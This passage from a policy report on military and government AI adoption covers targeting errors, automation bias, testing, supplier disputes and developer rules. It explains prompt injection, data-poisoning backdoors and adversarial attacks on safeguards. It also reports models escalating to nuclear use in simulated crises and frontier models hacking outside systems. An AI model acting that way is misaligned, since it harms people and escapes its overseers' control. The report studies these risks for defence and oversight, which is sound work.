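| Threats flagged | 99 | 9,900 |
| Harmless vehicles flagged | 999 | 900 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 9% | 92% |

An alert from the same detector is therefore much more likely to be right on a battlefield full of tanks than on a road full of farmers. To judge how far to trust alerts from a "99 percent accurate" system, a general also needs to know how rare threats are where it will be used.

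In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air-defense units shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in a 2005 report that allied aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions. Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare mistake was likely to kill somebody.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. In the first example, a reviewer who is also right 99 percent of the time would confirm 98 of the 99 real threats and wrongly approve about ten of the 999 false alarms. If the reviewer relies on the same faulty information as the detector, they could approve most of the 999.

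People can also misinterpret what an AI system correctly detects. In 2019, American special forces raided the Syrian hideout of the Islamic State's leader. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi reports that the three men inside were farm workers on their way home. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm.

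### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor. The Pentagon hasn't released its investigation, but officials have confirmed to several news organizations that the United States was involved.

The building had once belonged to an Iranian naval site. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an American analyst noticed in 2019 that it had changed and recorded this in an intelligence tool, but the tool wasn't connected to the official target database, and nobody updated the database. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers who had only the old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

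Semafor's sources blame people for the strike, while other reports also mention too much reliance on AI. The two explanations are compatible. An old database error can remain harmless for years if the military strikes ten sites a day and examines each one carefully. At 1,000 strikes a day, about one every 86 seconds, the error is more likely to reach a pilot before anyone notices it.

A fast campaign still leaves room to check targets, because the checks take relatively little labor. Spending an hour on recent images of each of 1,000 targets would take 1,000 hours, or about 42 people on duty around the clock for a day. Maven is supposed to save far more labor than that. Software could also compare old and new images and flag changes, such as a new playground at a site listed as a "naval facility".

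Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense departments on protecting civilians, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, "so they don’t get them". In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same error faster. The Minab strike is therefore evidence for adopting different tools as well as for more careful adoption. Joining the analyst's note to the target database is the kind of job that Maven's supporters say it does well.

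### How far operators trust the machine

Leaving the final decision to a person, the usual answer to worries about AI errors, protects civilians only if that person is willing to reject the AI's output and has enough time to check it.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested the first condition in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how thoroughly the AI system or analyst had supposedly been tested, and asked participants how much they knew about AI.

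People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. This overreliance leveled off among those who knew the most.

The participants were members of the public answering an online survey, with no lives at stake. Trained soldiers might do better, though they would have less time to think under fire. Still, the result is a reason for caution about a department where more than a million people have started using AI in less than a year. Someone who uses a chatbot every day to write emails may feel experienced with AI but know very little about why an image detector fails in fog.

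Experienced operators can over-trust a machine too. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot crews in 2003 used a largely automatic system and had learned in training to trust its software.

Feldstein is concerned about the second condition. He says operators in Iran had very little time to review each target, which makes it hard to keep meaningful human control. If a system produces recommendations faster than its operators can examine them, the operators will end up approving most of them.

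### Fewer people to test the weapons

Operators can learn how far to trust a system from realistic tests, in bad weather and against an enemy trying to fool it. In 1983, Congress created a Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee such tests independently of the people who buy and build weapons.

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's central weapons-testing office from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said the office duplicated other work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. Testing continues because the armed services have their own testers, but those testers answer to the services that want the weapons. The central office could tell Congress that a weapon didn't work.

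Hegseth halved the independent testing office seven months before he told the department to field new models within 30 days. The timing is bad because each new version can fail in new ways, so frequent updates need more testing. No public evidence connects the cut to any particular failure, but such evidence would be slow to appear.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the Pentagon's new AI strategy rewards fast adoption over reliability. This criticism is mostly fair. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on how fast each project deploys its AI. He also asked for measures of "mission impact", which could include reliability, but he didn't specify them.

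### New ways in for an attacker

A detector that worked well in last year's tests may do badly once an enemy learns to exploit its weaknesses. A Ukrainian drone maker told Air Force Times that automatic targeting detects fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

Chatbots and agents have a different weakness, called prompt injection. An attacker can hide instructions in a document or web page, and a model that reads the page may follow them. If the model can only write summaries, the attacker may get it to write a misleading one. If it can also send messages or change files, the attacker may get it to do those things too. Pentagon staff had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by April 2026, and it isn't clear how many of them can act without a person's approval.

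Someone could also tamper with a model before the Pentagon gets it. Alexandra Souly and colleagues showed in 2025 that 250 doctored documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, whether it had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. Their trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and frontier models are much bigger than the ones they tested. The result is still worrying because they had expected an attacker to need more documents for a larger model.

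Wider access to data brings a similar trade-off. Hegseth ordered any office that denies a data request from the Pentagon's AI office to justify the refusal within seven days. More sharing might have shown the analyst's note about the Minab school to the people choosing targets. But it also lets an intruder who takes over one account or agent reach more secrets.

Adopting AI can also make a military dependent on a single supplier. Until 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only large language model available in Maven. After Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over contract terms, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. The military was relying on it in a war at the time. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that replacing the model on classified networks would take a lot of work.

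The Pentagon has since made agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI and Google for those networks. That reduces its dependence on any one model, but Palantir still builds the software that connects them. Relying on one supplier is the quickest way to start, because each additional one requires more integration and security checks. But the supplier may later fail or raise its prices, or its product may have a flaw that affects every command at once.

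### Faster decisions in a crisis

AI might also make a war more likely to escalate if leaders use it for advice. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model could choose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

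In 95 percent of the games, at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave way completely, even when it was losing, and threats led to counter-threats more often than to concessions. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained when a game had no deadline but became much more aggressive as a deadline approached, which is a concern for anyone who wants to use AI to make decisions faster.

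Twenty-one games is a small sample, and developers have since replaced all three models. The models also faced no real consequences, and they may have been imitating the fiction and strategy books they were trained on, in which crises rarely end in quiet compromise. Without human players in the same games, it's hard to tell how much of the aggression came from the models and how much from the rules.

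The United States and China agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so Payne's setup is also far from current policy. His results are more relevant to the planning agents in Hegseth's strategy. A staff officer might ask an agent for five options and get five that are all more aggressive than an experienced diplomat would suggest. A person would still make the final decision, but would be choosing among overly aggressive options.

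### What delay costs

People who favor fast adoption reply that waiting isn't safe either. Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". The argument has two parts, and one has more evidence than the other.

The first argument for faster adoption is that people die because of delay. People make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking plane and shot it down, killing 290 people. The human analysts in the Pentagon's accuracy test were wrong 16 percent of the time. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and some of the unwatched video may have shown an ambush or a bomb being planted. AI would probably have saved some lives there, though nobody seems to have counted how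 many.

Ukraine provides better evidence. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of attack drones that hit their targets from 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. A pilot picks the target, and the software flies the last stretch, where Russian jamming would otherwise cut the connection. Without the software, an army would need about four or five times as many drones to hit the same number of targets. These figures are rough and come from people close to the Ukrainian effort rather than from a controlled trial, but the difference is large.

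That software does one narrow job after a person has chosen the target, and crews find out within minutes whether it worked. The Ukrainian drone maker was complaining about software that has to find targets by itself. Quick adoption seems much safer for the narrow job than for finding targets, because soldiers can see when the software fails and stop using it.

Repairing software is another task where delay is dangerous and mistakes are fairly easy to catch. If an agency waits a year to use AI to look for flaws in its own systems, criminals with similar tools have a year to look for them first. If the AI reports a flaw that isn't there, an engineer loses an afternoon checking it.

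The second part of the argument is that adoption deters enemies. This is plausible, since a government should be reluctant to attack a country that can hit 1,000 targets in a day. But it is very hard to test, because nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen. The Iran war gives it little support, since Iran kept fighting after 13,000 strikes.

By July, according to O'Connor, the American commander in the region had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Finding targets faster would not have helped much by then. Stanley said the Pentagon was very good at such tactical uses but had not prepared its supply chains for a war lasting months or years. AI that keeps ammunition and spare parts arriving might do more than a faster Maven to deter a rival wondering whether it could outlast the United States.

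## What rules for buying and using AI would make adoption serve security?

An agency can adopt AI quickly for jobs where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, such as searching its own software for flaws. It needs more checks where a mistake could kill someone before anyone notices the error. American rules partly follow this principle, but the government has rewritten many of them since 2024, and a revision of its main rule on autonomous weapons was still pending in early December 2026.

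### The rules now in force

In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), telling the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The accompanying framework banned some uses, such as removing people from the president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system and keep monitoring it.

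On June 5, 2026, Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), said NSM-25 had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates". EPIC, a privacy group, objected that the new memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect civil liberties.

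Trump still requires testing. He told agencies to make sure their AI is reliable and controllable, and gave officials 120 days to propose common test methods and minimum security practices. But he left most of the detail to later documents, including a classified annex, so outsiders may never be able to judge some of the rules.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued two memoranda on AI for civilian agencies. M-25-21 covers the use of AI. If an AI system will have serious effects on people's rights or safety, the agency must test it beforehand, train the staff who use it and monitor it afterward. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system unless a senior official grants a waiver. M-25-22 covers buying, and asks agencies to avoid depending on one supplier, for example by ensuring they can move their data elsewhere. Neither memorandum applies to national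 security systems, though Trump asked for military rules that match M-25-21 where appropriate.

### Testing, and the power to withdraw a system

Before relying on an AI system, a commander needs to know how often it fails in the conditions where the unit will use it. Showing that failures are rare takes many trials. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure, because a system that fails once in 1,000 uses would still have about a 5 percent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing that test.

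Running 3,000 trials in the 30 days Hegseth allows for fielding a new model would mean 100 a day. Software can run that many trials of a document-search tool overnight, but flying a drone 3,000 times to see whether it recognizes tanks in fog would take far longer.

An agency can save time by keeping a private set of test cases and running every new version on it. It can also run the new version alongside the old one for a while without acting on the new version's answers. With these methods, testing might take days for office software but still take months for a new weapon.

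Testing has to continue after deployment because enemies adapt. Someone outside the program also needs the power to withdraw a system that starts to fail. Withdrawal can be slow. After Hegseth declared Anthropic's Claude a significant risk in March, the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove it. A unit can stop using a faulty system at once only if it has kept alternatives, including people who can do the job without AI.

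The Pentagon's problem is mostly a shortage of people and follow-through. In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, made 13 recommendations on weapons testing. It found that Pentagon policies did not fully follow good practices such as involving testers early and repeatedly asking users for feedback, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

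A second GAO audit came out in October 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks it set itself in 2022 for using AI responsibly. It had completed about 55 percent, against a target of 76 percent for fiscal year 2025. The division that supports this work had filled three of its ten posts. The Pentagon also had no way to measure whether the finished tasks had made its AI more trustworthy. Filling the other seven posts would not slow anyone down, and it must be one of the cheapest safety measures available to a department of 3 million people.

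### More approval for higher stakes

If officials examine every AI tool equally closely, they will either delay harmless ones or rush dangerous ones. M-25-21 avoids this by putting the heaviest requirements on high-impact uses. Most of the office work on GenAI.mil could go ahead under one standing approval, and only the few systems that can do serious harm would be delayed.

Approving AI systems by purpose is weak because the purpose can change afterwards. An agent that drafts supply requests becomes more dangerous when someone lets it send them. Basing approval on a system's permissions would be safer, because a team would then need new approval before letting an agent send messages, spend money or control equipment.

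The Pentagon is also writing rules for particular uses. Its procedures for AI-assisted software development took effect on September 8, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*.

Graduated approval is common in medicine and aviation, but there is little evidence yet on how well it works for government AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) says that agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, and urges them to start collecting lessons from what they buy. Without those lessons, each agency has to discover the same problems for itself.

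### Human judgment over force

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which first appeared in 2012. It sorts weapons by what they can do without a person:

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself, but a person can watch and stop it.
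- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further human action.

The directive bans none of these. It requires every weapon to allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend a base or ship from incoming missiles are exempt, because a person would often be too slow to respond.

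This review need not take long if developers know what it involves. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide them, and experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that this made the process clearer without adding major new limits. It is hard to tell how well the review works, because the Pentagon refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon when DefenseScoop (2023) asked.

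The phrase "appropriate levels" has no agreed definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives an example in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. Nobody can tell from the directive whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

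The directive has a larger gap for software such as Maven. When a person picks a target from Maven's list and orders the strike, the weapon is at most semi-autonomous, so it needs no senior review, even if the person had almost no time to examine the target. The directive would therefore have done little to prevent the strike on the school in Minab.

Rules for targeting software could require recent images of each target and a record of who checked them. Commanders could test whether reviewers are paying attention, as airport security does by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. In a military exercise, trainers could slip known schools and hospitals into the target list. If reviewers approved them, the commander would know that the unit was working too fast. The test would take a few hours of training time. Armed forces don't seem to have published any trials of it.

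In NSPM-11, Trump ordered an updated directive within 90 days, or by early September. None had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the update might radically change the American approach. A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that a rapid rewrite could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked how Hegseth would limit those risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment.

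Congress could make the rules harder to rewrite. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would put the existing review into law, require a way for people to stop a weapon, and ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The central weapons-testing office would check that systems work against enemies who adapt, although the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought the Senate version's prospects were uncertain.

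### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Without such a law, Anthropic tried to set limits through its contracts. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Hegseth wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use". On February 24, 2026, he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

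Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and on March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". He used two laws, one that covers Defense Department contracts and one that can exclude a company from contracts across the government. Lawfare, a legal-analysis site, found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits, one under each law, and the courts disagreed. In California, a judge temporarily blocked the Defense Department designation in March and ruled against the government again in August (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

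The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., was more sympathetic to the government and in April refused to suspend the broader designation while the case continued. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war (order quoted in MLex, 2026). After the August ruling, the government told the appeals court that the California case concerned a separate decision under a different law (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026).

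On September 25 the appeals court upheld the broader designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to use Claude was a security risk, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. The full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major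 cases since 2018.

The government's best argument is that a commander has to know a system will still work tomorrow. A supplier that can change a model or refuse a mission can veto military decisions, although nobody elected it and its executives answer mainly to its owners. Commanders answer to the president, Congress and the courts. Lawfare's analysis accepts that Claude raises real questions about whether its supply is reliable, but finds serious legal problems with what Hegseth did.

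The strongest point on Anthropic's side is that "lawful" is a weak limit on technology that lawmakers haven't caught up with. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, which a secretary can rewrite. Agencies can also legally buy some personal data about Americans without a warrant, and AI makes it much easier to combine that data into a detailed record of someone's life. A supplier also knows its model's faults better than most customers do. Anthropic's lawyer told the court in May that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

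It would be better for Congress to set these limits by law than for suppliers to set them by contract. A supplier's prohibition stops applying when the military changes suppliers, and a company under commercial pressure can drop it, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. But until Congress acts, a supplier should be free to decline certain work openly. Labeling it a security risk for doing so may discourage other companies from voicing doubts about their products.

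The dispute also mixed up control over a model with limits on its use, which contracts can handle separately. To protect supply, the Pentagon could keep a fixed copy of the model on its own computers, approve every change, and require long notice before a supplier leaves. Trump adopted part of this in NSPM-11, which requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system without the government's approval. To set limits on use, the supplier could list the tasks for which it considers the model unsafe, and a named official would have to sign any decision to use it for them anyway. Negotiating such terms might take a few weeks, much less than the 180 days the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude.

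### More than one supplier

NSPM-11 also directs defense and intelligence agencies to bring in advanced models from several suppliers. If each of two suppliers has a 10 percent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, and the two risks are independent, the chance of losing both that year is 1 percent.

Models from different companies can share weaknesses, so a second supplier protects the military better against a contract dispute than against a clever attacker. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) showed that strings of text built to defeat the safeguards of open-weight models often worked on other companies' models too.

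A backup model is also of little use if nobody has connected it. An agency could switch a working unit to its second supplier for a day every few months to see what breaks. Connecting a second supplier might take weeks or months, but the Pentagon's rush to replace Claude is good evidence for doing that work early.

Another part of NSPM-11 could leave agencies with fewer suppliers. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly show "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, though this requirement can be waived for up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz note in their Council on Foreign Relations assessment that many people see this as a response to the Anthropic case. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, so excluding even one is a substantial loss.

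### Securing models on government networks

An AI agent on a government network can leak secrets even if no one steals a password. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) warned against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. An attacker could then hide instructions in the text that make the agent send out the secrets, a technique called prompt injection.

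A security standard could forbid that combination unless a person approves each outgoing message. It could also require agencies to limit each agent to the files it needs, log its actions, and check that nobody has altered the model. For most office tasks, this would mean some extra setup and an occasional approval. The government has long used similar rules for ordinary software, and Britain's cybersecurity agency thinks good practice would stop nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. There is less evidence on how well these rules control agents, especially ones that are good at hacking.

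### Reporting failures and near misses

Pilots in the United States can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has run the system since 1976 and has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that a pilot reports promptly. Pilots are more willing to admit a near miss on these terms, so airlines can learn from it before a fatal accident occurs.

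The military has no obvious equivalent for AI. Central Command could not say whether AI had been involved in strikes that killed a civilian. The Senate committee's bill would create a central record of AI failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and would require weapons to keep data on how they selected targets. The White House defined "AI incident response" in NSPM-11, but no duty in the public text uses the term.

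A short report takes minutes to write, and software can automatically record which model an operator used. The larger problem is that an enemy who obtained the reports would learn where American systems fail. The Pentagon could keep the details classified but share the type of failure with every unit that uses the same model.

### Paying for repairs

Using AI to find software flaws can make a country safer, but the flaws remain dangerous until someone fixes them. A review by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). On those figures, only about 4 percent are fixed, though some maintainers may have made repairs that the ledger doesn't show.

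If AI finds 100 flaws a week in a widely used program and its maintainers can fix 60, the backlog grows by 40 a week. Doubling the money for discovery would make it grow by 140 a week, while doubling repair capacity would shrink it. Many important programs depend on a few volunteers, who have to confirm that each flaw is real, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else.

AI can repair some software flaws as well as find them. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. Rules could require companies that use AI to find flaws to send a tested fix with each report, and governments could pay software maintainers to review the fixes. Neither measure would slow adoption of AI for defense, though finding each flaw would cost more.

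Maintainers also need to know which flaws to fix first. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). Since 2021 the US government has kept a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit and has set deadlines for civilian agencies to fix them. The list is a sensible place to start, but AI may help attackers exploit a larger share of flaws.

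A software repair protects nobody until people install it, and attackers can study the repair to learn about the flaw. A hospital with one overworked technician may need money for staff or newer equipment more than it needs another AI scanner. For now, an extra dollar probably does more good when spent on repairing flaws and installing the repairs than on finding more flaws, at least for software with a long backlog of unrepaired ones.

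### Replacing vulnerable encryption

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in some widely used cryptography make post-quantum migration more urgent. Michele Mosca (2018), in *Cybersecurity in an Era with Quantum Computers*, offers a simple test of whether an organization is late:

**years the data must stay secret + years needed to switch > years until attackers can break the old encryption**

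Some secrets will leak too early if the time they must stay protected, plus the time needed to switch to new encryption, is longer than the time until attackers can break the current encryption. For example, a hospital that must protect records for ten years and needs three years to switch is already late if attackers will be able to break its encryption within 13 years. Mosca had quantum computers in mind, but the test works equally well for attacks that AI discovers.

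An organization looking for old cryptographic methods has to check the equipment it bought from others too. It can then first replace the methods that protect long-lived secrets or software updates. In 2024 the White House estimated that the switch would cost civilian agencies about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. Finishing sooner would bring those costs forward and probably increase them.

Buying rules can do a lot to help security. Under guidance that predates the AI discoveries, the NSA planned to require, from January 2027, that new equipment for national security systems support post-quantum methods. Civilian agencies could demand the same, because buying compatible equipment is much easier than replacing incompatible equipment later.

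Switching quickly is also risky because researchers have had less time to attack the newer methods. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for the new standards, in about an hour on a single processor core. The United States hadn't adopted SIKE, and the methods it did adopt use different mathematics. An organization can reduce the risk by combining old and new encryption so that an attacker has to break both, but this makes the switch more complicated.

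### The policies compared

| Policy | Cost in speed | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before and after deployment | Days for office software, months for weapons | Strong that tests find faults; weak on the Pentagon's current practice |
| Power to withdraw a system | Almost none until someone uses it | Moderate; removing Claude showed the need for a replacement |
| More approval for higher stakes | Small for most uses, large for a few | Moderate in other fields, weak for government AI |
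| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Unknown, but lower when the process is clear | Weak, because the Pentagon keeps reviews secret |
| Checks on people who approve targets | Minutes to an hour per target | Moderate that people over-trust AI; weak on remedies |
| Contracts that separate supply from limits on use | Perhaps weeks of negotiation | Weak; mostly untried |
| Several suppliers | Weeks or months at the start | Moderate against disputes, weak against shared flaws |
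| Security standards for agents | Extra setup and some approvals | Strong for ordinary software, weaker for agents |
| Incident reporting | Minutes per report | Strong in aviation, little for military AI |
| Money for software repair | None | Moderate; the backlog is large, but counts are incomplete |
| Post-quantum migration | Months or years of work | Strong that recorded data is at risk; timing uncertain |

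## What rules for developers would reduce the pressure to cut corners?

Agencies can test the AI they buy, but by then the developer has decided how fast to build it and which precautions to take. Rules for developers can influence those decisions through safety checks or speed rules. Safety checks, such as audits, are used to assess whether a company takes enough precautions. Speed rules change how much a company gains by hurrying, for example by limiting how fast every company may improve its models.

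Suppose it takes a month to test properly whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. An auditor can confirm that OpenAI ran the test, but OpenAI still loses a month to any rival that ran a quicker one. If a law makes every American developer wait the month, testing properly doesn't put OpenAI behind its American rivals. A safety check can have the same effect if the checker can stop a release, because a company that skips the test will then reach the market later than one that ran it.

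### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, after a summer in which several companies' models had broken into outside systems, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of protection that frontier developers should have:

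- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks the controls too.
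- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved.

The board committee could make it harder for executives to dismiss safety warnings. On the day of the signing, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If the people who run the controls also report to directors, executives can't suppress a warning by themselves, though the directors still have to act on it.

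The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signers accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The signers also declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The principle is sensible, but the pressure to cut corners comes from what other companies are doing, and the accord doesn't limit how fast any of them may develop AI.

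The accord initially had no deadlines. On December 3, the companies agreed to several with the White House's AI task force, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company should form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

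Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline, and the companies don't have to publish what the auditors find. Each company will also choose its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset the company. Financial auditing had a similar weakness. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies, but no such body inspects AI auditors.

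Even so, the accord could prevent some accidents. Audits are well suited to finding mistakes that a company would want to fix anyway, like the configuration error that connected Anthropic's models to the internet.

### How much audits would help

Gan applied the model of three racing labs to the accord. If audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. Under a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

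Labs respond to audits by speeding up, which offsets some of the reduction in risk. They speed up because extra safety work means that a month's delay prevents less harm, while the prize for arriving first stays the same. By Gan's formulas, the risk would have fallen to roughly 46 percent if the labs had kept their old pace, so their extra speed cancels about a quarter of the benefit. Gan found a similar effect when safety research became more productive instead of receiving more computing power. With a 25 percent increase in productivity, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the old pace, but only to 66 percent once the labs sped up.

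Gan's conclusion that the accord won't slow the race shouldn't be mistaken for a finding that audits are useless. A fall from 75 to 53.6 percent would be a huge improvement. The common rule does so much better partly because it cuts capability research almost to nothing, which no government seems likely to order. Gan also tested milder limits, with safety spending left at 5 percent:

| Limit on capability research | Risk if one lab obeys it | Risk if all three labs obey it |
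|---|---|---|
| No limit (labs choose 50% of computing power) | 75% | 75% |
| 10% of computing power | 68% | 52% |
| 5% of computing power | 65% | 40% |

A common limit of 10 percent on capability research therefore does about as much as raising safety spending fivefold.

The model probably exaggerates how much the labs would speed up. When its labs spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety, they put the other 75 percent into capability research and leave none for customers. They can do this because Gan leaves revenue from customers out of their goals. If a real company stopped serving customers, its investors would soon object.

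Gan also doesn't model the audits themselves, and the signers of the accord didn't promise to spend any particular amount on safety. An audit might uncover a dangerous fault and persuade the board to stop a project, but the labs in the model choose one level of research at the start and never change it. The model gives a good reason to expect companies to keep hurrying after they hire auditors, but it is much less useful for predicting how many accidents the auditors will prevent.

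### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals from members of Congress go further than the accord, but none is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

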